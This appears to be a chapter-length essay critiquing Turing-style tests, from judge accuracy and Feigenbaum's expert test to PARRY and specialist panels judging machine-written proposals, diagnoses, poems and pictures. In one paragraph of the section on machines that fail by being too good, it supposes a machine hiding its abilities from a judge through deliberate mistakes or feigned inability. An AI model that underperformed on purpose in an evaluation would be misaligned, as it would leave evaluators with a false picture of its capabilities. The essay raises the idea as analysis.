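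| Task | People: human answers | People: machine answers | Classifiers: human answers | Classifiers: machine answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Captions | 67% | 46% | 72% | 83% |
| Word associations | 58% | 47% | – | 91% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 65% | 67% |
| Main colour | 55% | 61% | – | – |
| Three objects | 53% | 63% | 90% | 72% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 79% | 80% |

People were right about 53 to 58 percent of the time on every task, averaged across the two kinds of answer. The classifiers did better than people on every task except colour, where people did better.

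The classifiers often managed this with less information. The caption classifier never received the photograph, and the conversation classifier received single sentences, while people read the whole chat. Blenderbot was the easiest chatbot for the conversation classifier to recognise, but when it talked to another machine, people took it for human 67 percent of the time, slightly more often than they did the speakers in real human conversations (64 percent).

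But the comparison was unequal, because the classifiers had been trained on many labelled answers and the people on none. Zhang and colleagues then retrained the language classifiers on only as many examples as people had seen in the practice rounds. With this little training, the classifiers did worse than people on captions, better on word associations, and about the same on conversations. Much of their advantage therefore came from having more training examples.

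The trained classifiers also lost some accuracy when they judged a machine that was missing from their training examples. They still beat people on captions and word associations but did slightly worse on conversations. ChatGPT, judging without any examples, scored almost 10 points below people on captions and did poorly on conversations. AI judges therefore do not have a general ability to recognise other machines. A classifier trained on the right examples can find traces that people miss, but a chatbot that is simply asked to judge may not find them.

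### Humans mistaken for machines

People in the six-task study mistook between 33 and 47 percent of the human answers for machine answers, depending on the task. They mislabelled a third of the human-written captions, for instance, and almost half of the object lists.

The errors here do not seem to come from judges expecting to meet a lot of machines, which would make them call more people machines. Zhang and colleagues told one group of judges that exactly half the answers were human, and it made no significant difference. On the language tasks, judges called more than half of all answers human.

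Some of the errors were probably guesses. A list of three objects gives judges little information, and most people don't know what human eye movements look like. When the researchers laid the same eye movements over different pictures, judges scored only 50 percent. But they noticed an extreme oddity, such as a gaze that never left one random spot, 82 percent of the time.

Judges make other errors when they rely on signs of machine writing that also appear in many people's writing. In *A moral Turing test*, people read justifications for moral and other choices and said whether a person or a language model had written each one. They did better than chance but were right less than 75 percent of the time. The length of a justification, its typos, its use of "I" and words such as "lives" and "save" influenced their verdicts. A person who writes at length, checks the spelling and considers how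 many lives a choice would save could easily look like a machine to such a judge.

These mistakes matter more when most of the work is human. Suppose a magazine receives 1,000 stories, 100 of them written by machines, and its readers are as accurate as the people who judged conversations for Zhang and colleagues. They would flag 47 of the machine stories and 306 of the human ones, so 87 percent of the flagged stories would be by people. With the accuracy of the conversation classifier, they would flag 67 machine stories and 315 human ones, so 82 percent would still be by people. A Turing test with equal numbers of humans and machines does little to reveal this problem unless the organisers publish the human pass rate.

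### What to report about the judges

Clark and colleagues ask researchers to publish the instructions and training they give to judges. Readers also need to know where the judges came from and whom the organisers excluded. Clark and colleagues rejected 445 workers, nearly a fifth of the total, for reasons such as vague or copied explanations. Had they kept those workers, they would have been measuring a less careful group. Gender and education seem to matter less, as Zhang and colleagues found no significant differences by either. They also found that people in their laboratory did about as well as online workers on captions and word associations, and slightly better on conversations.

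A report on a Turing test should say what the judges gained by being right. Clark and colleagues paid their first group $1.25 for completing five passages, and people paid by the task earn more by working quickly. Rahimov and colleagues paid a bonus for correct verdicts in their three-party test. Nobody has isolated the effect of such a bonus, but readers can reasonably put more trust in a machine's success if the judges it fooled had money at stake.

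"Experienced with AI" is too vague to describe a judge's practice. A report on a Turing test should include how often the judges use language models, which ones, and for what. Someone who learned to spot GPT-4 by its long answers may do badly with GPT-5. The report should also give the date of the test.

The report should say whether its score describes an average judge, the best judge or a group vote. A panel of five made the single error in 300 articles, while the scores in the study by Zhao and colleagues are averages over people who each gave one verdict. An organiser who wants to say that nobody can tell a machine's work from a person's should also train a classifier on the same kind of output, to look for differences that even the best judges missed.

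## Feigenbaum's expert test

In 2003 the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum proposed a harder version of the Turing test, in which a leading specialist questions the machine about the specialist's own field. In most Turing tests the judges are students or online workers, and the machine only has to chat or write a short text. Feigenbaum set out the rules in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* and named the test after himself to avoid "possibly polluting Turing's legacy".

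The organisers choose three fields of natural science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, the machine plays against a member of the US National Academies, which elect the country's most distinguished researchers. The judge is another member from the same field and doesn't know which witness is the machine. The judge sets problems, asks questions and requests explanations or theories, as one might with a colleague. An astrophysicist might describe an odd dip in a star's brightness, then ask both witnesses what could cause it and what observation would prove them wrong.

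The judge tries to pick the colleague at the end, so this is a three-party test. The organisers can repeat it with other pairs of Academy members to get better statistics. They can also limit the conversation to the field's own jargon, so that the machine doesn't need a full command of everyday language. The machine succeeds if the judge in one of the three fields cannot reliably tell it from the human.

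Feigenbaum did not set a time limit or a number of rounds. He allowed up to ten fields but did not say how many the machine would then have to win.

### Depth instead of breadth

Feigenbaum liked Turing's test because it gave the field a clear goal, but he objected that the judge has to combine many different abilities into one verdict about how human the witness seems. He imagined a machine that equalled Einstein at devising physical theories but handled ordinary language badly. It would fail Turing's test, though physicists would presumably be very glad to have it.

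Feigenbaum had a personal reason to care about capable programs that would fail Turing's test. He had worked since 1965 on expert systems, which solve difficult problems in one narrow area using a large store of specialist knowledge. Some performed at a world-class level, and NATO used one in its Air Operations Center during the Bosnian campaign. None could have passed the test, because they were built for specific tasks and could do little else.

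Feigenbaum thought Turing's test mainly measures breadth, since the conversation can turn to anything people do or care about. His own test was meant to measure the depth of a machine's reasoning, "that which distinguishes the Einstein from you and me". He thought depth would be easier to achieve than breadth, because computer scientists were better at reasoning methods than at collecting knowledge.

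The same essay gives a reason to doubt that the test isolates reasoning. Feigenbaum argues that knowledge matters more than clever inference. If he fell ill at his desk, he writes, he would want his colleagues to rush him to Stanford's medical school, not to the mathematics department, even though the latter has powerful reasoners. He also expected a machine's success in his test to come largely from its knowledge of the field. A judge who identifies the machine may have noticed a weak argument, a missing fact or just an odd turn of phrase, and the verdict alone doesn't show which.

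Feigenbaum's guess that a machine would pass his expert test before a general one also looks doubtful. Language models acquired their breadth by training on huge amounts of text, and GPT-4.5 could pass a general conversation test by 2025. Nobody appears to have published a test comparing a machine with an Academy member under Feigenbaum's rules, so it is unclear when a machine could first have passed one.

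Feigenbaum allowed for partial success, which critics such as Grosz found missing from Turing's test. Before passing the full test, a machine could show that it performed like someone finishing a college degree in the subject, then a master's, then a doctorate.

### One judge out of three

Feigenbaum based the mark of one field in three on Jim Gray's goal of winning the imitation game 30 percent of the time. Feigenbaum's mark is a share of fields rather than of rounds, so the two are less similar than they look.

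Suppose the astrophysicist can only guess, while the other two judges are always right. The machine wins half its rounds in astrophysics and none in the other fields, or 17 percent overall, so it passes Feigenbaum's test but misses Gray's goal. Now suppose a machine wins 30 percent of its rounds in every field. It meets Gray's goal, but each judge is right 70 percent of the time, which is clearly better than chance given enough rounds, so the machine fails Feigenbaum's test.

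With few rounds, the system will almost certainly pass. If there are ten rounds in each field, a judge who guesses will get eight or more right about 5.5 percent of the time and nine or more right about 1 percent of the time, so a judge needs nine correct answers to beat chance at the usual 5 percent level. The table shows how often good judges would reach that threshold, and how often at least one of three equally good judges would miss it.

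| How often each judge is right in the long run | Chance that a judge gets at least 9 of 10 | Chance that the machine passes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | 15% | 99.7% |
| 80% | 38% | 95% |
| 90% | 74% | 60% |
| 95% | 91% | 24% |

A judge who is right 70 percent of the time falls short of the required score in 85 percent of ten-round tests, so a machine facing three such judges passes nearly every time. Even against three judges who are right 90 percent of the time, it would pass more than half the time.

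The machine passes if just one of the three judges fails to beat guesswork, and even a judge who is usually right can fail if there are too few rounds. If each judge is right 70 percent of the time, it would take about 60 rounds per field to have a better than 80 percent chance that all three beat guesswork. At an hour per round, that would be 180 hours of questioning by some of the busiest scientists in the country.

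Organisers still use very short tests. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) describes a system that writes reports on patients with rare diseases. Clinicians each saw five pairs of reports, one generated and one published, and picked the one they thought a language model had written. The researchers counted clinicians who were right on at most three pairs as not consistently distinguishing the two. They acknowledge that someone guessing at random would be counted this way 81 percent of the time. A clinician who could spot the generated report 70 percent of the time would still be counted this way in 47 percent of cases, so readers can learn very little about the reports from the result.

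### PARRY and the psychiatrists

Specialists had already judged a program, PARRY, three decades before Feigenbaum's proposal. The Stanford psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues wrote PARRY to imitate a patient with paranoia.

PARRY checked each of the interviewer's sentences for hostile or friendly intent. An insult raised a number that stood for anger, a threat raised one for fear, and either one raised mistrust. The program then chose a prewritten reply to suit these levels. In one interview it complained about people staring at it and about crooked gambling at a racetrack. The real patient in the matching interview believed that the Hell's Angels had arranged to have him killed.

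Colby and Franklin Hilf reported the test in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews...* (1972). Eight psychiatrists each interviewed a patient and PARRY by teletype, without knowing that a program was involved. Colby and Hilf then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which patient was the program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. The researchers also sent the transcripts to 100 computer scientists, who might be better at recognising a program, and 32 of the 67 who replied were right.

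Later accounts give other figures. According to the website History of Information, 33 psychiatrists made the correct identification 48 percent of the time. In the 1972 report, the computer scientists scored 48 percent and the psychiatrists scored 51 percent.

Both scores are close to chance, but a follow-up the next year makes them much less impressive. For *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (1973), Colby and Hilf built a version of PARRY that gave its stock replies at random, regardless of what the interviewer typed. They paired its transcripts with those of real patients and sent them to 200 psychiatrists. Of the 69 who replied, 34 picked out the program, so the random version did as well as the real PARRY.

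The psychiatrists also rated the replies on several scales, and they gave the random version much higher scores than the patients for failing to understand language, disordered thought and bizarreness. They had noticed these problems but presumably took them for symptoms. The transcripts contained good evidence, but the judges could not use it to reach a correct verdict.

In similar ratings, the ordinary PARRY differed from the patients on seven of twelve scales. For example, it seemed angrier and more suspicious than the patients, but less deluded. Colby and Hilf concluded that asking which patient is the machine is too coarse, and that the separate ratings were more useful because they showed what to fix.

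Colby and Hilf also admitted that their program would fail if the expert judges could conduct the interviews themselves. Colby later tried this with ten psychiatrists, who each interviewed a patient and PARRY for 30 to 60 minutes. Five of them identified the program, which again matches what guessing would produce, though ten verdicts are too few to be conclusive.

PARRY's judges were specialists, as in Feigenbaum's test, but the human witness was a patient rather than a colleague. This made the machine's task far easier, because an evasive or confused reply is believable from someone who is seriously ill but would quickly expose a machine posing as an astrophysicist.

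### Proposals, diagnoses and abstracts

In recent studies, specialists have tried to tell machine work from a colleague's, but almost always with finished texts. In one of these studies, *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026), graduate students and postdocs wrote one-page plans for eight research projects, mostly in astrophysics and cosmology. Mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote plans for the same projects. Four faculty members or senior postdocs then read all 32 plans without knowing who had written them.

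The reviewers recognised 79 percent of the machine plans and 72 percent of the human ones. This gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4, so these models were at least as easy for them to recognise as ELIZA was for online judges in 2024. They were suspicious of plans with a tidy five-step structure, round-number timelines and no citations. They trusted plans that cited particular papers or used informal jargon such as "blobs". Nobody had told the models to pass for human, and a prompt asking for citations and a less regular timeline might have removed some of these clues.

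Individual reviewers were right between 59 and 88 percent of the time. The lowest score was 19 out of 32, which guessing by coin toss would equal or beat about one time in five. If this reviewer had been the only judge in a Feigenbaum test, the machines would have won, even though the panel as a whole recognised them fairly easily. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, identified all 32 plans correctly.

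Medical diagnosis comes closer to the depth of reasoning that Feigenbaum wanted to test. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) built Dr. CaBot, a system that searches the medical literature and writes a differential diagnosis. This is a reasoned discussion of the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms. They compared the system with expert physicians who had discussed the same cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Five specialists in internal medicine read pairs of discussions of 31 cases and judged who had written each one.

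The physicians were right about only 16 of the 62 discussions, or 26 percent. One physician praised CaBot's "human speech patterns" and found "AI speech patterns" in the human expert's text. If the physicians judged the two texts in a pair together, the 62 verdicts count as only about 31 independent ones, but the result is still clearly below chance.

Like the judges who preferred GPT-4.5 to real people, the physicians could tell the two sources apart but mislabelled them. Feigenbaum asked only whether the judge could do better than chance, so CaBot would pass by his rule. The physicians also rated CaBot's discussions higher than the experts', and they may have assumed that the better text was the human's.

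The physicians could not question either author. CaBot can answer follow-up questions, so researchers could run the same comparison live, with the judge asking why the author ruled out a certain disease or which blood test should come next.

Other studies have not given the machine an expert problem to solve. In *Confidence without consensus?* (2026), Hack, Resnik and colleagues had three models write abstracts from the text of 15 published urology studies. Eight urologists, seven of them still in training, read these along with the original abstracts. They correctly identified 62 percent of the human abstracts and 49 percent of the machine ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.3.

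For Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, the d′ was only about 0.06, because the urologists judged its abstracts to be human almost as often as the real ones. GPT-5.5 was easier to recognise, perhaps because its abstracts contained about twice as many numbers as the other abstracts. The judges' confidence did not predict their accuracy, and they agreed with one another no more than expected by chance. But the abstracts summarised research that other people had done, so the study shows only that a model can write like a urologist, which is a much smaller achievement than reasoning like one.

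A study of exam questions comes closer to separating content from style. For *Human or Machine? Assessing AI's Ability to Generate Game-Theory Questions* (2026), the economists Benjamin Golub, Annie Liang and Marciano Siniscalchi collected game-theory problems from university teachers and had GPT-5 write others. A second model rewrote all the problems in the same style. The judges, 67 students who knew the subject, earned 50 cents for each correct answer.

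Each student judged 40 problems, and on average they were right 50.9 percent of the time. Golub and colleagues nevertheless conclude from all 2,680 verdicts that the two kinds of problem differ, with a p-value of 0.014. The p-value depends on their choice of test, which shuffles the labels on the problems. A simpler calculation that treats every verdict as an independent coin toss gives a p-value of about 0.18.

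Better evidence comes from programs trained on measurable features of the problems, which identified the source of new problems 67 to 70 percent of the time. The most useful feature was the length of the solution compared with the length of the question. The teachers' problems needed more reasoning for each line of set-up, which is close to what Feigenbaum meant by depth. The students did not reliably notice this difference, so detecting a lack of depth may take more than one specialist's verdict.

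Elsewhere, the results depend heavily on the machine and on who prepares its work. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues found that three physicians recognised at least 98.6 percent of the answers that a 2023 version of ChatGPT gave to hospital doctors' questions about drugs. Its answers were more than twice as long as the human ones. In *A multitask framework for automated interpretation of multi-frame right upper quadrant ultrasound* (2026), radiologists' accuracy was 85 percent on machine-written ultrasound reports but only 46 percent on edited reports. An edited report is a joint product, so it is weak evidence of whether the machine could pass a specialist's test unaided.

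The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) covers several more panels of specialists. Eight spine surgeons could not tell whether a person or a machine had written applicants' personal statements, and 45 mental-health clinicians could not tell machine advice from experts' advice. With thesis-like passages, 63 German university lecturers did slightly better than chance, recognising 57 percent of the machine texts and 64 percent of the human ones. These studies mostly test whether a text sounds professional. A surgeon has no special advantage in judging a personal statement, and none of the writers had to defend what they had written.

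### Machine-written papers in peer review

Peer review puts machine work in front of specialists who have a professional reason to look for mistakes. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, call peer review a kind of Turing test for The AI Scientist, their system for producing machine-learning papers. The system proposes an idea, checks it against earlier work, writes and runs the experiment code, and writes up the results.

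With the organisers' permission, they submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that a machine had written some of the workshop's 43 papers, but not which ones.

One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average needed for acceptance. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but Yamada and colleagues had decided beforehand to withdraw any machine-generated paper that passed review. The other two papers scored too low to be accepted.

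The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, so three papers of ordinary quality would have had about a 97 percent chance of at least one acceptance. One acceptance out of three is therefore a modest result, though with so few papers it could be bad luck. Yamada and colleagues judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32 percent. People had also chosen the most promising ideas and drafts at each stage, although they did not change the text.

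This differs from Feigenbaum's test mainly in that the reviewers scored the papers and did not have to say who had written them. A reviewer could have felt sure that a machine wrote the successful paper and still have given it a 7. The result is evidence that the paper was good enough for a workshop, but it does not show whether a specialist could have recognised its source.

The reviewers also could not interview the author, and an interview can reveal a good deal. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes an experiment at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, one of its editors-in-chief, picked ten papers that were about to be rejected without review and invited their authors to talk. One author withdrew the paper, another was too busy, and a third did not turn up. Shah spoke to the other seven.

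Three papers had authors who could not answer basic questions about them, such as what a symbol meant or which part of the paper supported a claim in the abstract. This raises the suspicion that a language model wrote the papers for them. Shah's sample was small and included only papers already facing rejection, so it doesn't show how common this is.

The interviews identified people who did not understand their own papers, but they would not necessarily identify a machine, because a current model that had written a paper could probably explain its notation. Feigenbaum's judge can ask the harder questions needed to find the model's limits, such as why the experiment used one comparison and not another, or what result would have changed the conclusion.

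### Failing by being too good

Feigenbaum saw that his test would stop working for a machine far beyond human level. He wrote that such a machine would be easy to pick out because it would offer solutions and theories that no human had yet reached. He guessed that the hundredth-anniversary issue of the *Journal of the ACM*, due in about 2053, would be able to publish results from such machines.

In mathematics they came much sooner. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof is 17.4 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with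 several proof-checkers, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The mathematician Kit Yates writes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that people will look back on this as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking.

Suppose a number theorist had judged a Feigenbaum test a week earlier and asked both witnesses for a proof. A machine that produced one would have lost the round, because no human had a proof and the judge could therefore have identified it as the machine.

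The judge would also have had trouble with the explanation. A human colleague who had proved a theorem could sketch the main idea on a blackboard. Feigenbaum expected a superhuman machine's ideas to be "rigorous upon explanation", but the Riemann proof, though rigorous, so far has no explanation that people can follow. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

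A judge could not check 17 million lines during an interview either. Without a proof-checker, a correct proof of that length looks much like confident nonsense, and the judge would answer "machine" in both cases. So if judges identify a machine every time, the organisers cannot tell from the score whether it was much worse or much better than the specialist. They would have to ask the judges about the answers, as Colby and Hilf did with their rating scales.

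A machine could avoid this kind of failure by hiding what it can do. Turing expected a machine in his game to make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, and a machine in Feigenbaum's could say that the Riemann hypothesis was beyond it. The machine would still have to answer the judge's other questions as well as an Academy member would, so passing would show a minimum level of ability, which the machine might exceed.

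A machine may do somewhat better than the human witness without being identified. The physicians who judged CaBot rated its diagnoses higher than the experts' and usually took them for human work. A better answer exposes a machine only if the judge knows that no person could have produced it, and specialists' sense of this can go out of date very quickly. Aaronson recalls that someone at a dinner asked how many more years AI would need to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He advised against being sure of such things, and the next morning he woke to news of the proof.

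## Tests of finished writing, pictures and music

Someone looking at a painting cannot ask for the reasoning behind it, as a specialist who doubts an answer can. The result of a finished-work test therefore depends heavily on what the organisers chose beforehand.

In an invented test of a program that writes limericks, the organisers have it write 200 and print the best ten. In a live test the judge sees every reply, so nobody can throw away the bad ones. The organisers also need ten human limericks for comparison. If they take these from a school magazine, the program may do well because the human limericks are weak. If they take Edward Lear's, some readers will already know them and answer correctly without judging the writing, and others may find the Victorian wording so odd that they suspect a machine. The same program could have a different fooling rate depending on which human limericks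 the organisers choose.

Turing-type tests are among the most common ways to evaluate generated music with listeners, according to *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025). The survey warns that the few pieces in a test may not represent what a program usually produces. The music used for comparison can also be too weak, as in the survey's example of a program trained on students' compositions. Listeners who compare its pieces with students' work may hear no difference because both are amateurish. Listeners also need some knowledge of the style, since a person who can't say what makes a Bach chorale distinctive will not notice when a machine gets it wrong.

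### Ariza's "toy tests"

In 2009 Christopher Ariza, a composer and programmer, argued that listening tests of this sort are not Turing tests. *Generative Music Evaluation* (Loughran and O'Neill, 2016) describes two designs from his argument. In a "musical directive toy test", the judge sends an instruction, such as a style, to two hidden composers, one human and one machine, and decides which of the resulting pieces is the human's. In a "musical output toy test", the two composers may share a style or a set of instruments, but the judge does not influence what they write. Most tests of finished poems, pictures and songs follow the output design.

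The word "toy" comes from Harnad. He used it for a test of anything less than the full range of human abilities, according to *Meeting 24, Discussion*, a set of 2010 lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare that uses the same terms.

Ariza's main objection is that these tests do not require language. In a conversation, the judge can reason about whether a reply is false, irrelevant or inconsistent with an earlier one. A piece of music cannot be false, so listeners may decide by taste as much as by logic, and someone who dislikes a piece may call it machine-made. Loughran and O'Neill report the conclusion that further tests would do more to explore "the limits of musical judgement" than to improve music programs.

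The MIT OpenCourseWare notes say that every musical test carried out by the time they were written had reported a win for the computer. That would be odd if such tests could tell good programs from bad ones. The notes also describe an experiment by the composer David Soldier, who recorded children aged 2 to 9 playing instruments they did not know how to play. Five sophisticated adults tried to tell the recordings from real free jazz and were right in 5 of 8 trials. Random guessing would do at least that well more than a third of the time. The sample is tiny, but even a larger one with the same result would not show that the children had mastered free jazz.

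Another question in the notes is whether such a test examines the machine at all. About 2,000 visitors to a 1992 AI conference tried to tell Mozart's music from imitations by the composer David Cope's program. Cope said the exercise had "absolutely no scientific value". Programs like this one learn from a composer's existing works, so some of what convinces listeners may be the composer's own work.

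Ariza was right that judges in these tests can't ask questions, and that this is a large loss. The difference in how much the tests depend on taste is less clear, because many judges in live conversation tests also report only a feeling. Organisers could give judges back some control by using the directive design, which has become easy to run now that generators accept written instructions. A judge could ask both composers for a sad waltz and then for the same tune at double speed. None of the tests described below let the judge give such instructions.

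### Poems by ChatGPT and by famous poets

Readers had trouble recognising machine poetry long before language models. In 1990, Kurzweil reported a "poetic Turing test" in which 16 judges answered 28 questions about who had written what and were right 48 percent of the time.

The best-known modern version is *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery. They chose five fairly short poems by each of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the contemporary American poet Dorothea Lasky. They then asked ChatGPT-3.5 to write short poems in the style of each poet and kept the first five for each, whatever their quality.

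Smithsonian Magazine reports that 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by one poet and five imitations. They knew who the poet was and had to say whether each poem was genuine. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) puts their accuracy at 46.6 percent. With more than 16,000 judgements, the shortfall from 50 percent is too large to be due to chance.

In a second experiment, described by Nature Asia, another 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and originality. Those who weren't told who wrote the poems rated ChatGPT's higher than the poets'. Of two other groups, one was told that all the poems were written by humans and the other that all were machine-made, and these labels changed their ratings.

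Porter and Machery think readers took clarity as a sign that a person had written the poem. ChatGPT's poems state their subject and mood plainly, while the human poems often need rereading. Readers who explained their verdicts used phrases like "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems. They also expected to like human poems better, so when they enjoyed the simple ones more, they concluded that a person had written those. This would explain why they did worse than chance.

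The title of the paper is misleading, though, because the two sets of poems are easy to tell apart. *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) gives a rule that needs no feeling for poetry: a poem is ChatGPT's if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a series of four-line stanzas that rhyme AABB or ABAB. The rule correctly classifies about 88 percent of both the machine's poems and the poets'. Davis found it by looking at these same poems, so some of its success is hindsight. But it also correctly classifies as human 85 percent of the 702 poems in a printed anthology, so it does not depend on an unusual choice of poets.

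Readers missed an obvious clue. Most knew little about poetry, since 90.4 percent read it a few times a year or less, and two thirds were not at all familiar with the poet they had to judge. Readers with more experience did not do measurably better. Davis expects that anyone shown five examples of each kind beforehand would score very highly. That seems likely here. Short training helped readers of GPT-3's prose only a little, but rhyme and stanza length are much easier to check than anything those readers learned.

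The choice of poets and poems also put the human work at a disadvantage. Four of the five Chaucer poems were in Middle English, and other poets in the set, such as T. S. Eliot and Sylvia Plath, did not write mainly for mass appeal. Davis suggests that Longfellow, Kipling or Dorothy Parker might have been better received.

Keeping the first five attempts avoided selecting the machine's best work, but it let in some copied verse. One of the "Chaucer" imitations was the opening of the *Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing. A reader who recognised Chaucer's words and answered "human" would have lost a point. One of the Emily Dickinson imitations began with a complete stanza by Dickinson.

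The experiments show that people who rarely read poetry will mistake simple rhymed verse for a famous poet's work if they are given no examples. ChatGPT-3.5 is now very old, and Davis's rule might well fail against a newer model that varied its verse forms.

### Stories and essays

A much larger study of fiction, *StoryScope* (2026), used classifiers instead of readers. It covered 10,272 writing prompts, each with one story by a human author and one by each of five language models. The researchers described each story by 304 narrative features, which describe how the writer conceived and told it, and trained classifiers to separate the human stories from the models' stories.

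Even after the researchers edited the stories to remove differences of style, the classifiers reached a macro-F1 of 93.9 percent. An F1 score combines the share of a group's members that the classifier finds with the share of its picks that belong to the group. Macro-F1 averages this score over the groups, so a small group counts as much as a large one. This is useful here because machine stories outnumber human ones by five to one. A classifier that called every story machine-made would be right 83 percent of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 45 percent.

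The five models made similar narrative choices, while human authors made rarer ones. On a rarity scale from 0 to 1, human stories averaged 0.71 and machine stories 0.49. A reader who judges one story cannot see this similarity, but an editor who had read a hundred machine stories might notice the same plot choices recurring. A test with one story per reader therefore probably underestimates how recognisable machine stories would be to someone who reads many of them.

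Human judges vary widely in how well they identify AI-generated prose. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged short self-descriptions and were right 50 to 52 percent of the time. Specialists judging longer texts did better in *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, a 2025 study that gave medical and humanities experts pairs of texts by ChatGPT and by students. Both groups could identify ChatGPT's texts by their style and wording, whether or not they knew the subject.

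The essay study compares its results with Turing's prediction of 70 percent. It acknowledges that nobody talked to the machine, but says the reader conducts an "internal dialogue" when comparing two texts. "Dialogue" is the wrong word for this, because the reader supplies both sides.

The choice of answers given to judges also affects the score. *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, a small 2025 study, let judges answer that a text was a mixture of human and machine writing. They were right only 19 percent of the time overall. Many chose this middle answer, which they gave for 12 of 30 purely human texts and 17 of 30 purely machine-written ones.

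With those answers left out, only the texts that the judges called purely human or purely machine-made remain. The judges were right about 5 of 18 human ones and 3 of 13 machine ones, or 26 percent overall. Guessing would be expected to give 50 percent, so they too seem to have had a wrong idea of what machine writing looks like. But comparing the headline figure of 19 percent with a score from a two-answer test would greatly exaggerate how badly they did.

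### The "Lovelace test" of pictures

A study of pictures shows that the same score can count as a pass or a failure. In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, Gajewska (2025) tested 46 Polish master's students of cognitive or computer science on images from DALL-E 2, a picture generator OpenAI released in 2022.

The name honours Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician who wrote about what computing machines might create. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues proposed a Lovelace test in 2001, which a machine passes if its designer cannot explain how it produced its work. In a 2014 version by Mark Riedl, a judge sets requirements for a work and decides whether the machine has met them. Gajewska's students set no requirements, so theirs was an ordinary test of finished work.

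For each pair, Gajewska chose a DALL-E 2 picture that OpenAI had posted on its social media accounts, then looked for a human picture with a similar subject and style. Students saw five pairs. For each, they read that an AI had created one picture and a person the other, and answered "Which image was created by AI?"

| DALL-E 2 picture | Human picture | Students who were right |
|---|---|---:|
| A shiba inu as an astronaut | *Cat*, Léa Roche | 50.0% |
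| A dog in a bath, smoking a cigar | *Labradoodle*, Lee Ann Shepard | 80.4% |
| A reworking of Klimt's *The Kiss* | *The Kiss*, Gustav Klimt | 93.5% |
| Donald Trump | Donald Trump in drag, Alfredo Rodriguez | 87.0% |
| An astronaut riding a horse | *Is Anyone Out There*, Alan Bean | 65.2% |
| All five pairs | | 75.2% |

Overall, the students were right 75.2 percent of the time, far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. If a machine has to be indistinguishable from a person, DALL-E 2 clearly failed. The students' sensitivity (d′) was just under 1, higher than the 0.74 that corresponds to Turing's prediction and slightly lower than that of judges tested with ELIZA.

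Gajewska also compared the students' score with 70 percent and found that it was not significantly higher. The study concludes from this that DALL-E 2 deceived judges at least 30 percent of the time, as Turing had predicted. But DALL-E 2 fooled the students in only 24.8 percent of their answers, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that it reached 30 percent. The study counts even the dog in the bath as deceiving at least 30 percent of the students, although 37 of the 46 were right about it.

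The 95 percent interval for the students' accuracy runs from about 69 to 81 percent, so an accuracy of 70 percent is just possible, though most of the interval is higher. Testing Gajewska's figures for a difference from 70 percent in either direction gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is not significant. Testing only whether accuracy is above 70 percent would give about 0.04, which is significant. The picture generator therefore fails against a mark of 50 percent. Against the 30 percent mark, the result depends on whether the generator has to be shown to pass or shown to fail.

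One pair included a famous painting, *The Kiss*, which also had a large effect on the result, because anyone who knew it could answer from memory. Without that pair, the students were right 130 times out of 184, or 70.7 percent, almost exactly Turing's figure of 70 percent. OpenAI's pictures had also been public, so some of the computer science students may have seen them before.

The students then judged three pictures one at a time and were right only 46.4 percent of the time. Gajewska calls this the "viva voce" version, although it involves no questioning. Two thirds recognised DALL-E 2's picture of teddy bears mixing chemicals as AI work. Half wrongly thought AI had made a picture by the digital artist Mike Winkelmann, and 78 percent thought a person had made DALL-E 2's picture of a melancholy golden retriever in a diner, in the style of Edward Hopper.

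Gajewska suggests that single pictures are harder to judge because the judge cannot look for the "less ideal" of two. Other evidence also indicates that comparison helps judges, but this experiment can't confirm her explanation because the single pictures were different from the paired ones. There were also only three single pictures, and the one of the retriever accounts for much of the low score.

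The students' reasons often contradicted one another. Some attributed a dog in a spacesuit to a machine because the idea seemed chaotic, while others attributed it to a person because it seemed creative. One group argued that only a human would know enough about politics to paint Trump in drag, but another thought the pictures of him looked like the jumble a machine produces from a list of keywords.

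### Liking a picture and thinking it human

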